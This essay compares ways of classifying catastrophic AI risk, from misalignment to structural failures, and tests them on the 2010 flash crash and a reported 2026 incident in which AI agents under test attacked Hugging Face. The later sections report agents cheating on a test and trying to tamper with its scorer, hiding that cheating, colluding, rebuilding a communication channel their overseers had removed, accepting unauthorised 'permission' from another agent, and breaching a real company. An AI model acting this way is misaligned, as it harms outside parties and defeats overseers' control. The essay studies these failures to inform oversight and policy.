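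This definition is important for the defence because, if the reason for a harmful output lies inside the system, engineers can in principle find it by examining the system. Shah and colleagues contrast this with the other three areas, where an investigator also has to look at how people are using the system. They propose a principle called informed oversight, under which overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judged the output correctly. For example, an overseer could ask about the side effects of a plan, and a dishonest answer would leave traces in the system's internal processing. Whether this will work in practice is an open question, especially for systems much more capable than their overseers.

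Shah and colleagues group risks that similar measures would reduce. They separate misuse from misalignment because stopping a hostile person requires different measures from stopping a hostile system. To prevent misuse, a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, restrict who may use it, and prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). To address misalignment, the developer can improve the feedback used in training, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge to assess. In case that fails, the developer can also limit the system's permissions and monitor it closely, as it would an employee who may be disloyal.

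They also say that the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and may leave something out. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, and the developer would then need the measures for two areas. Critch and Russell's decision tree, by contrast, assigns every harm to exactly one type. The four areas are closer to a plan for dividing up work than a full classification of catastrophes.

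Dividing the work this way can still cause problems if each team looks only at its own area. A system that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a user who wants to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods probably have this side effect, though methods without it are possible in principle. A developer's choice of alignment method therefore affects the risk of misuse. To prevent catastrophic misuse of aligned AI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more robust systems, controls that limit harm whatever a system's goals are and, above all, good governance.

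### Why structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category than the other three, but leave them for future work. A structural risk often needs its own remedy, and that remedy often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer has little power to create. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution, so choosing one may require a wider political debate.

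They set mistakes aside for a different reason. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual release and automatic checks on a system's actions, should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They mention one exception, military use, where competition could lead armed forces to deploy a system even though an error would be disastrous. The safety engineering would exist in that case, but incentives would discourage people from using it.

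Leaving structural risks to others is a reasonable division of labour, and Shah and colleagues describe governance as "equally if not more important" than technical work. They also show how much their own plan depends on governance. A single company can take the recommended measures against misuse, but these protect the public only if every leading developer takes similar ones, because a criminal blocked by one company can switch to a less secure model. Similarly, if one developer races ahead without regard for safety, the restraint of the others may achieve little.

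A developer is a good place to intervene when the systems involved are all copies of its product, as they were in the blackout. The developer could have issued one update that made all four utilities' copies buy part of their power early, and no utility would have gained an advantage over the others. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the blackout would be a structural risk if the copies count as four systems, but not if they count as a single system, because changing that system's alignment would have prevented the blackout.

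Suppose instead that each utility had bought its software from a different developer. A developer that made its product more careful would have raised its customer's costs, and the customer might have switched to a competing product. Developers would therefore have faced much the same pressure as the utilities. The intervention defence is strongest when a few developers supply a whole market.

In 2021, Rohin Shah made a narrower argument about priorities. He compared Critch's Production Web with a similar story by Paul Christiano. He thought both stories depended on a failure of coordination and a failure of alignment, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either failure. He guessed that, given the work already under way, a little more technical research would have more effect if it focused on alignment.

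Shah added that for any particular person, this difference probably mattered less than which topic interested them more. His guess was limited to technical research, so it is no reason for a diplomat or a competition lawyer to change jobs. The value of extra work on a problem changes as other people take it up, so his 2021 guess may no longer hold even for technical researchers.

### Changing the behaviour of a whole group

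Critch's example of people walking to a restaurant supports the opposite approach. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* explains that persuading everyone can be easier than persuading one person because a group's agreement may be fragile. Persuading one walker to go home means persuading her to leave her friends, but the whole group may happily go somewhere else if you tell them there is an hour's wait for a table.

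In the check-in game, too, a rule for both companies would have required much less sacrifice than restraint by one. But information alone would not be enough for the companies, because each board would still gain by dropping its check-ins, whereas news of a long wait changes what each walker wants to do.

Critch described preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result. His post contains few specific rules. He said that he was describing problems before solutions, and that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. This is a fair reply to someone who denies the danger, but it is less helpful to someone who accepts it and is deciding what to work on.

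Critch did offer a reason why remedies might look scarce. In 2021, he thought that almost no researchers took a technical approach to both existential risk and group processes. Many computer scientists were already training AI systems together and studying how they formed alliances or overused shared resources, but few of them worked on existential risk. If he was right, structural risks may have seemed hard to address partly because few people with the relevant skills had tried. He also cited research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, so regulators may be able to learn from industries where this happened.

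Critch and Russell later made more specific proposals. On reporting companies' use of computing power, they cite Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who suggested that the US government require companies to report large clusters of AI chips, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 chips, 10^27 operations and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Inspectors can check these without knowing any AI system's goals.

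Critch and Russell also want their proposed global monitoring institutions to assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the whole "algorithmic economy". They suggest that regulators could be helped to classify algorithms by diagrams similar to the standard ones engineers already use to describe how software systems work and how people interact with them. They expect the analysis to need a new discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

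These proposals show that sociotechnical classifications can also point to specific places to intervene, but some are much further from being usable than others. A government could require reports on chips fairly soon, whereas nobody yet knows how to judge the combined behaviour of the world's algorithms. Critch and Russell also warn that if only some jurisdictions regulate, their rules may only affect where harmful algorithms operate.

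An analyst can also look for points of intervention without relying on the category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* supplements its scores with step-by-step maps of particular scenarios, which suggest measures specific to each. For risks with feedback loops or cascading effects, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to find dangerous interactions even when every component works as intended. In the blackout, someone tracing the steps from the instruction to the power cut would find the daily check regardless of how the case was classified.

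### What fraction of the risk is structural?

Someone deciding between these approaches might ask how much of the total risk comes from misalignment and how much from structure. An invented example shows why the question has no single answer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and two remedies are available. One solves alignment, and the other solves coordination among companies and governments:

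| | Coordination unsolved | Coordination solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | 20% | 8% |
| Alignment solved | 2% | 1% |

Solving alignment alone removes 18 percentage points of risk, solving coordination alone removes 12, and solving both removes only 19. The separate reductions can't simply be added, since their sum of 30 points is more than the whole risk.

If 20 of 100 equally likely futures end in catastrophe, then in the simplest case that fits the table, solving alignment is the only way to prevent seven of these catastrophes, and solving coordination is the only way to prevent one. Either remedy would prevent another 11, and neither would prevent the last one. The separate reductions, 18 for alignment and 12 for coordination, add up to 30 because both include the same 11.

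Critch quotes an example of such a case from the research group AI Impacts. A man called Bob uses an AI system that gives him a great business, while the system's values come to determine the future. The outcome is good for both of them and bad for everyone else. The catastrophe required both Bob's misuse and the system's misalignment, so it would be arbitrary to attribute all of it to either cause.

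Game theorists often divide a joint result with the Shapley value. It gives each contributor the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. With two remedies, there are two orders:

- If alignment comes first, it removes 18 points, and coordination then removes 1 more, from 2% to 1%.
- If coordination comes first, it removes 12 points, and alignment then removes 7 more, from 8% to 1%.

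Alignment's share is 12.5 points, the average of 18 and 7, and coordination's is 6.5, the average of 12 and 1. The shares add up to the total of 19. Across the 100 futures, each remedy's Shapley value is the number of catastrophes that only it could prevent plus half of the 11 that either could prevent.

This is a fair way to divide the reduction, but other rules are just as consistent with the facts:

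| What the analyst counts as structural | Points of risk | Share of the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that solving coordination alone would prevent | 12 | 60% |
| Only what solving coordination would add after alignment | 1 | 5% |
| Coordination's Shapley share | 6.5 | 32.5% |

Two people could therefore agree about every number in the example even if one says that most of the risk is structural and the other says that hardly any of it is. If Shah was right about the two stories, and eliminating either failure would prevent nearly all the catastrophes, they could disagree even more, putting the structural share almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

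Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a risk would fall if incentives changed, which avoids dividing up the total. Here the risk would fall by 12 points if alignment remains unsolved, but by 1 point if somebody solves it. Anyone who gives an estimate should therefore say what they assume about the other remedy.

The Shapley value also depends on how the analyst lists the remedies, even when the risks stay the same. Suppose that solving alignment requires two advances, one against specification gaming and one against goal misgeneralisation, and that neither helps without the other. If the analyst lists the two advances separately, coordination removes 12 points when it comes first or second and 1 when it comes last. Its share rises from 6.5 to about 8.3 points, and each advance in alignment gets about 5.3.

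Remedies can also reinforce each other. For example, better methods for checking which AI systems another country is running might make a treaty possible. The two remedies could then achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and judging them separately would understate the value of both.

### Feasible, authorised and likely

None of these shares tells anyone what to do next. People who say that a category shows where intervention is possible may mean that a remedy is technically feasible, that somebody has the authority to carry it out, or that somebody will probably do so. For the blackout, these come apart:

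| Remedy | Is it feasible? | Who has the authority? | Will they probably do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test several copies in one simulated market | Yes | The developer | Only if customers or the law demand it, because testing costs money and delays sales |
| Keep a minimum reserve of power | Yes | Each utility | Probably not alone, because competitors without a reserve could charge less |
| Agree to buy some power early | Yes | The utilities together, unless competition law forbids it | Perhaps, if each can check that the others comply |
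| Check daily how much power each utility has secured | Yes | The regulator, if the law lets it demand the data | Probably, if it has enough staff and knows about the danger |

When the danger comes from a system's own behaviour, agent-centred categories are usually better guides to technical feasibility than sociotechnical ones. An engineer who knows that a system learned the wrong goal from correct feedback can try training it in more varied situations. Knowing that five companies share accountability for the system would not help the engineer find that fix. But in the blackout, all four remedies are technically simple, so feasibility is no reason to prefer one over another.

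Whether agent-centred categories show who has the authority to intervene depends on how many organisations have to act. They work well when one developer controls the system, because that developer can retrain it without asking anyone else. Critch and Russell's tree is more useful when several companies contribute to a harm, because it first divides cases by whether any group is primarily accountable. If no group is, a government may have to give someone the authority to act. Neither kind of classification solves the problem that no legislature has authority over all countries.

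Sociotechnical classifications are most useful for predicting whether anyone will act, since they include what each party stands to gain. A developer will probably repair a system that annoys its customers, but it has less reason to pay for a test that mainly protects the customers' neighbours. An analyst who looked only at the system's goal would miss this difference. Supporters of regulation should be cautious for the same reason, because companies that profit from weak rules will resist stronger ones.

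An intervention that would remove less risk can still be the better one to fund if it is more likely to succeed. In the invented example, suppose a funder can support either an alignment programme with a 10% chance of success or a coordination campaign with a 20% chance. If nobody else is likely to solve either problem, the alignment programme removes 1.8 points of risk on average (10% of 18), and the campaign removes 2.4 (20% of 12). The campaign is the better choice, although alignment would remove more risk if it succeeded and has almost twice the Shapley share. Coordination is the better choice whenever its chance of success is more than one and a half times that of alignment.

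The funder also has to consider what other people will do. The campaign removes only 0.2 points on average if others are certain to solve alignment, while the alignment programme still removes 0.7 if others are certain to solve coordination. Shah's claim about the margin also depends on what others will do, and to test it a funder would need estimates of success that neither kind of classification provides.

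### Who runs the safeguards

A safeguard may not work in an organisation that has adopted it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) makes this point in a failure-mode analysis of how AI could lead to a catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail for that to happen. These barriers include the evaluation, monitoring and authority of the people around an AI system as well as the system's technical limits.

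Human review is their clearest example. A reviewer can control a system only if they have usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Suppose a utility requires an employee to approve all 1,000 of its AI system's daily power orders. In an eight-hour day, the employee has less than 29 seconds for each. The utility can truthfully report that a person approves every order, but the employee will probably notice very little. Sienicki and Sienicki would judge the arrangement by whether it works in practice. The utility might do better to let the system place small orders within fixed limits and send the employee only the decisions that could cause a shortage.

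The same model can also be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. If a company lets a model read a database but not change it, the model cannot damage the records directly. Another company may let the same model edit the database, or have employees who carry out whatever it recommends. A developer that tests only the model will miss these differences. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' view that misalignment is a property of the system, because a misaligned system can do much more harm with some permissions than with others. But the developer may have little control over Shah and colleagues' second line of defence, since the customer often decides what the system may do and who watches it.

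Sienicki and Sienicki describe the overall problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to control them. The gap can widen even if the model stays the same, for instance when a company connects it to new tools before anyone has tested the combination. They write the gap as a subtraction but warn that the two quantities have no common scale. A single score could also hide a serious weakness. A utility with excellent monitoring and well-trained staff might score highly on average but still lose power if nobody on the night shift has the authority to buy more.

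Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often safeguards fail, so it cannot show whether money spent on organisations would prevent more harm than money spent on models. It treats misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways because they may need different safeguards. For example, a utility that wants to stop its AI system from hiding a shortage needs an independent source of information about its power supply. If its managers know about the shortage and prefer the savings, that information will help only if it reaches someone who can overrule them.

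## How would each framing classify real events?

Anyone using the blackout as an example can state what the managers knew, but investigators of a real event have to find that out, and the heading they choose affects where they look. The American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and the attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 are both documented well enough for a comparison, though neither was a catastrophe.

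### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost more than 5% of its value in about five minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. Critch and Russell classify the crash as diffusion of responsibility and put the temporary loss at over $1 trillion.

In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to a large investor that wanted protection against a fall in the shares it held. The investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a leading share index. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, though the same investor had once taken more than five hours to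 sell that many.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. The reselling raised the number of trades, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a rule like this sells about 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until 20,000 have changed hands, it sells about 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

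The fall in the futures price ended after the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. Critch and Russell write that humans were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage. This is true of the thousands of share trades that exchanges later cancelled because the prices were absurd. But the automatic halt came first, so the crash is better evidence for safeguards installed in advance than for human intervention afterwards.

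In a 2017 paper, the economist Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors used the trading records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 traded during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, so an investigator looking for a malfunctioning program would have found nothing unusual about them. Their normal behaviour made the market fragile when somebody sold an unusually large amount very quickly.

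An agent-centred classification is hard to apply here. The selling algorithm was a fixed rule that did what the investor had told it to do. The instruction was arguably badly specified because it ignored the price, but that would be the investor's mistake. The high-frequency traders' programs were also operating as usual.

### Does one deliberate offender change the classification?

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. They said that on the day of the crash, his orders had at times made up at least a fifth of all sell orders for the futures contract. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

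Sarao's guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched off his program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. The American authorities argued that he contributed to the crash. After studying the trading data, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it.

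The first question in Critch and Russell's tree is whether one unified group was primarily accountable. Showing that the crash could not have happened without Sarao would not be enough to answer "yes", because it might not have happened without the large sale either. On the present evidence, the harm therefore still counts as diffuse, even though Sarao was breaking the law.

Even if better evidence made Sarao primarily accountable, the crash would not count as deliberate harm. He deliberately deceived other traders to make money, but presumably did not expect his program to disrupt the whole market. The analyst would therefore answer "no" to the next question and classify the crash as "bigger than expected".

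Regulators could act before they had an answer, because a trading pause works regardless of who is selling or why. In June 2010, three months before the joint report and almost five years before Sarao's arrest, the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices move sharply.

### Three ways to classify the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems when agents running on them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on the test and that 700 joined the attack, in which they copied private code and data. OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat, while the research organisations METR and Redwood Research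 found that their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as misaligned. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a harm counts as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, so the classification depends partly on what the agents knew. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but the written reasoning that OpenAI published in August makes it hard to believe that this was true of all of them. One agent called its actions "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

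Both technical causes in the DeepMind group's scheme probably played a part. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded models for cheating in complicated ways, which is specification gaming. It thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. The agents then cooperated where they were supposed to work alone, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation.

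The agents wanted high scores, but that goal explains their behaviour only in combination with a mistaken belief. Most already had the answer to their task, but they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, because a published description of the test said so. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An investigator who knew the agents' goal but not this belief would have struggled to explain why they continued for days after finding the answers.

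The case also gives some evidence about how long such goals last. The agents kept up their efforts for several days, and one passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, but all of this happened within a single test. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which falls short of the takeover in Ajeya Cotra's story.

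An analyst could instead classify the attack as group behaviour. Agents divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to collect whatever might be useful to the others. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company and paused. It went ahead when another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline, although that agent had no authority to give permission. A developer that studied each agent alone could miss this problem, because the agent that paused had made a sound judgement at first.

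Some agents refused to take part, but the attack continued without them. OpenAI had also removed the agents' communication channel in early July, and the agents had set up another within days. Critch's robust processes are supposed to behave this way.

It is less clear that the process was agent-agnostic. One internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%. We can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to join when given the chance, because we don't know how many copies of each model had that chance. If it was, changing the model might have prevented most of the harm. A fair test would give different models the same tasks and the same opportunity to communicate.

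The attack was also a failure by OpenAI, which ran the test without the safeguards it uses for its public products. When OpenAI later tested the model with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had not used its system for monitoring models' reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

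The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now wants to reward them for stopping safely when a task is impossible. An engineer could call this change a repair to the agents' goals, while a safety manager could point out that people had chosen to give agents that tended to keep going tasks that might have no solution.

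OpenAI's handling of early warnings is an example of the problem of many hands within one company. A team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how far the agents' communication had gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test.

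OpenAI's response covers all three classifications. The company is changing how it trains models to behave on impossible tasks, teaching agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and setting clearer rules on who can stop a test. A company that does all of this doesn't need to decide which failure was the main one, but a court or a regulator with limited time may have to.

### The attack in the accountability tree

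The attack did not harm a whole society, but Critch and Russell's questions are still a useful test. The answer to the first question is "yes", because OpenAI created both models. The second question is whether OpenAI expected the models to have a major impact. The model that drove the attack was for internal research only. Critch and Russell give "a lab leak" as an example of "bigger than expected", and that label would fit if OpenAI thought of the model as an experiment that would never affect anyone outside the company.

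It is hard to believe that OpenAI expected so little. It was testing the models to find out what they could do, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The third question, about expected risk, is therefore the one in dispute. The attack was "worse than expected" if OpenAI believed that its test environment would contain the agents, and willful indifference if it foresaw a substantial risk and went ahead.

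California's case amounts to the second of these answers. It alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. No court has tested these allegations. Nobody seems to think OpenAI wanted the attack. Even Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

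Read literally, the third question would classify almost every accident during a test for dangerous abilities as willful indifference, because a company that runs such a test has some reason to expect danger. A fairer question would be whether the company expected this particular test to endanger outsiders. The warnings in May and June are much better evidence on that question than general statements about the risks of AI.

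### Whom the investigators questioned

The investigations that followed the attack looked for different evidence:

| Investigator | Whom or what it examined | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts, with help from OpenAI staff | What the agents did and why |
| OpenAI | Its agents' records and its own response | Misalignment, missing safeguards and slow escalation |
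| California Attorney General | OpenAI | Safeguards, company culture and public assurances |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible violations of consumer protection law |

METR and Redwood's investigation was the most agent-centred. Their agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Their findings explain much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why nobody stopped them.

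METR had already called for a broader inquiry. The Decoder reported that it wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review these investigations. An investigator who asks how a motive arose will also have to ask who chose the training tasks and who approved the test conditions.

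State governments approached OpenAI directly. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, presents the attack as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. It describes the model as "released" by OpenAI, although the main model involved was for internal use only.

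The FTC issued its subpoenas in the autumn. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. It also reportedly planned to seek testimony from senior executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. Marketing materials would do little to explain why an agent cheated on a test, but they could show whether a company had misled its customers about safety.

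The investigators' powers may have shaped their questions, and therefore these differences, more than any way of classifying AI risk did. METR and Redwood examined what their agreement allowed, and the FTC has authority over companies but not over AI agents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

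Misalignment may well be a problem for every laboratory, but that does not explain why OpenAI left its monitoring system off. The reply shows how a company can use a technical category to present its own failure as everyone's problem. But talk of rogue AI did not stop officials from investigating the company. Some headlines about the lawsuit still used the phrase, so people could read about rogue agents and the company's responsibility in the same article.

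### When the developer blames the test

Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's explanation differed from OpenAI's. According to a July 2026 report by the Anadolu Agency, its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Calling a test "misconfigured" places the fault in its setup. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a practice network but accidentally connects it to a real one. If the agent has no way of knowing this, it has done what the company asked, and the DeepMind researchers would call the harm a mistake. If the agent works out that the target is real and continues, it may be misaligned as well. The configuration error is the same in both cases, so an investigator would also need to know what the agent had noticed before ruling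 out misalignment.

Responsibility could also extend beyond the developer. If several developers hired the same contractor to set up their tests, one error by the contractor could cause incidents at all of them. Investigators who studied each model separately might treat the incidents as unrelated and miss the common cause, which comparing the contracts would reveal. Replacing the contractor's faulty setup would help every developer.

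Better settings are not enough if nobody acts on an alarm. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. California alleges that OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, OpenAI did not follow its own rule, even though the rule was right.

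### Are structural risks from agents still theoretical?

Four months before the attack on Hugging Face, Stein (2026) wrote in *How are AI agents used?* that structural risks from agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that let agents change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of all tool use.

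The statement about structural risk comes from the study's review of earlier research, not its results. Stein counted tools and downloads, which cannot show how often groups of agents cause harm. His examples of structural risk include many agents withdrawing money from banks at once and agents flooding government websites designed for people. In each example, the harm comes from the widespread use of agents in place of people.

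By that standard, the Hugging Face attack does not refute him, because it happened during a private test and a single company controlled nearly everything the agents were doing. But one part of the theory has now been observed, since hundreds of agents influenced one another and caused harm that none of them had been told to cause. The flash crash is an older example of the same general danger, with much simpler programs and many more companies. Structural harm from AI agents in public use can therefore still reasonably be called "mostly theoretical", but harmful interaction between automated systems is not speculation.

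Stein's method would be more useful for anticipating another flash crash than another Hugging Face attack. In a trial with the British government's financial authorities, he tracked tools for making financial transactions. A sudden rise in the use of these tools could warn regulators that many agents were starting to act in the same market. But an experiment inside an AI company would not show up in public downloads.

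Both events were also unusually easy to study because they were sudden, somebody noticed the damage quickly, and computers had recorded what happened. A gradual loss of human influence over an economy might have no obvious starting date and no single victim to report it, so its absence from a list of incidents is weak evidence that it is not happening. People also managed to stop both events, so we can learn little from them about a process that people could not stop.

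Even the record of sudden incidents is incomplete. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, but if both figures are correct, roughly two-thirds of them were missing from the public record. Estimates based on that record of how often agents, groups or organisations were at fault could easily get the proportions wrong.
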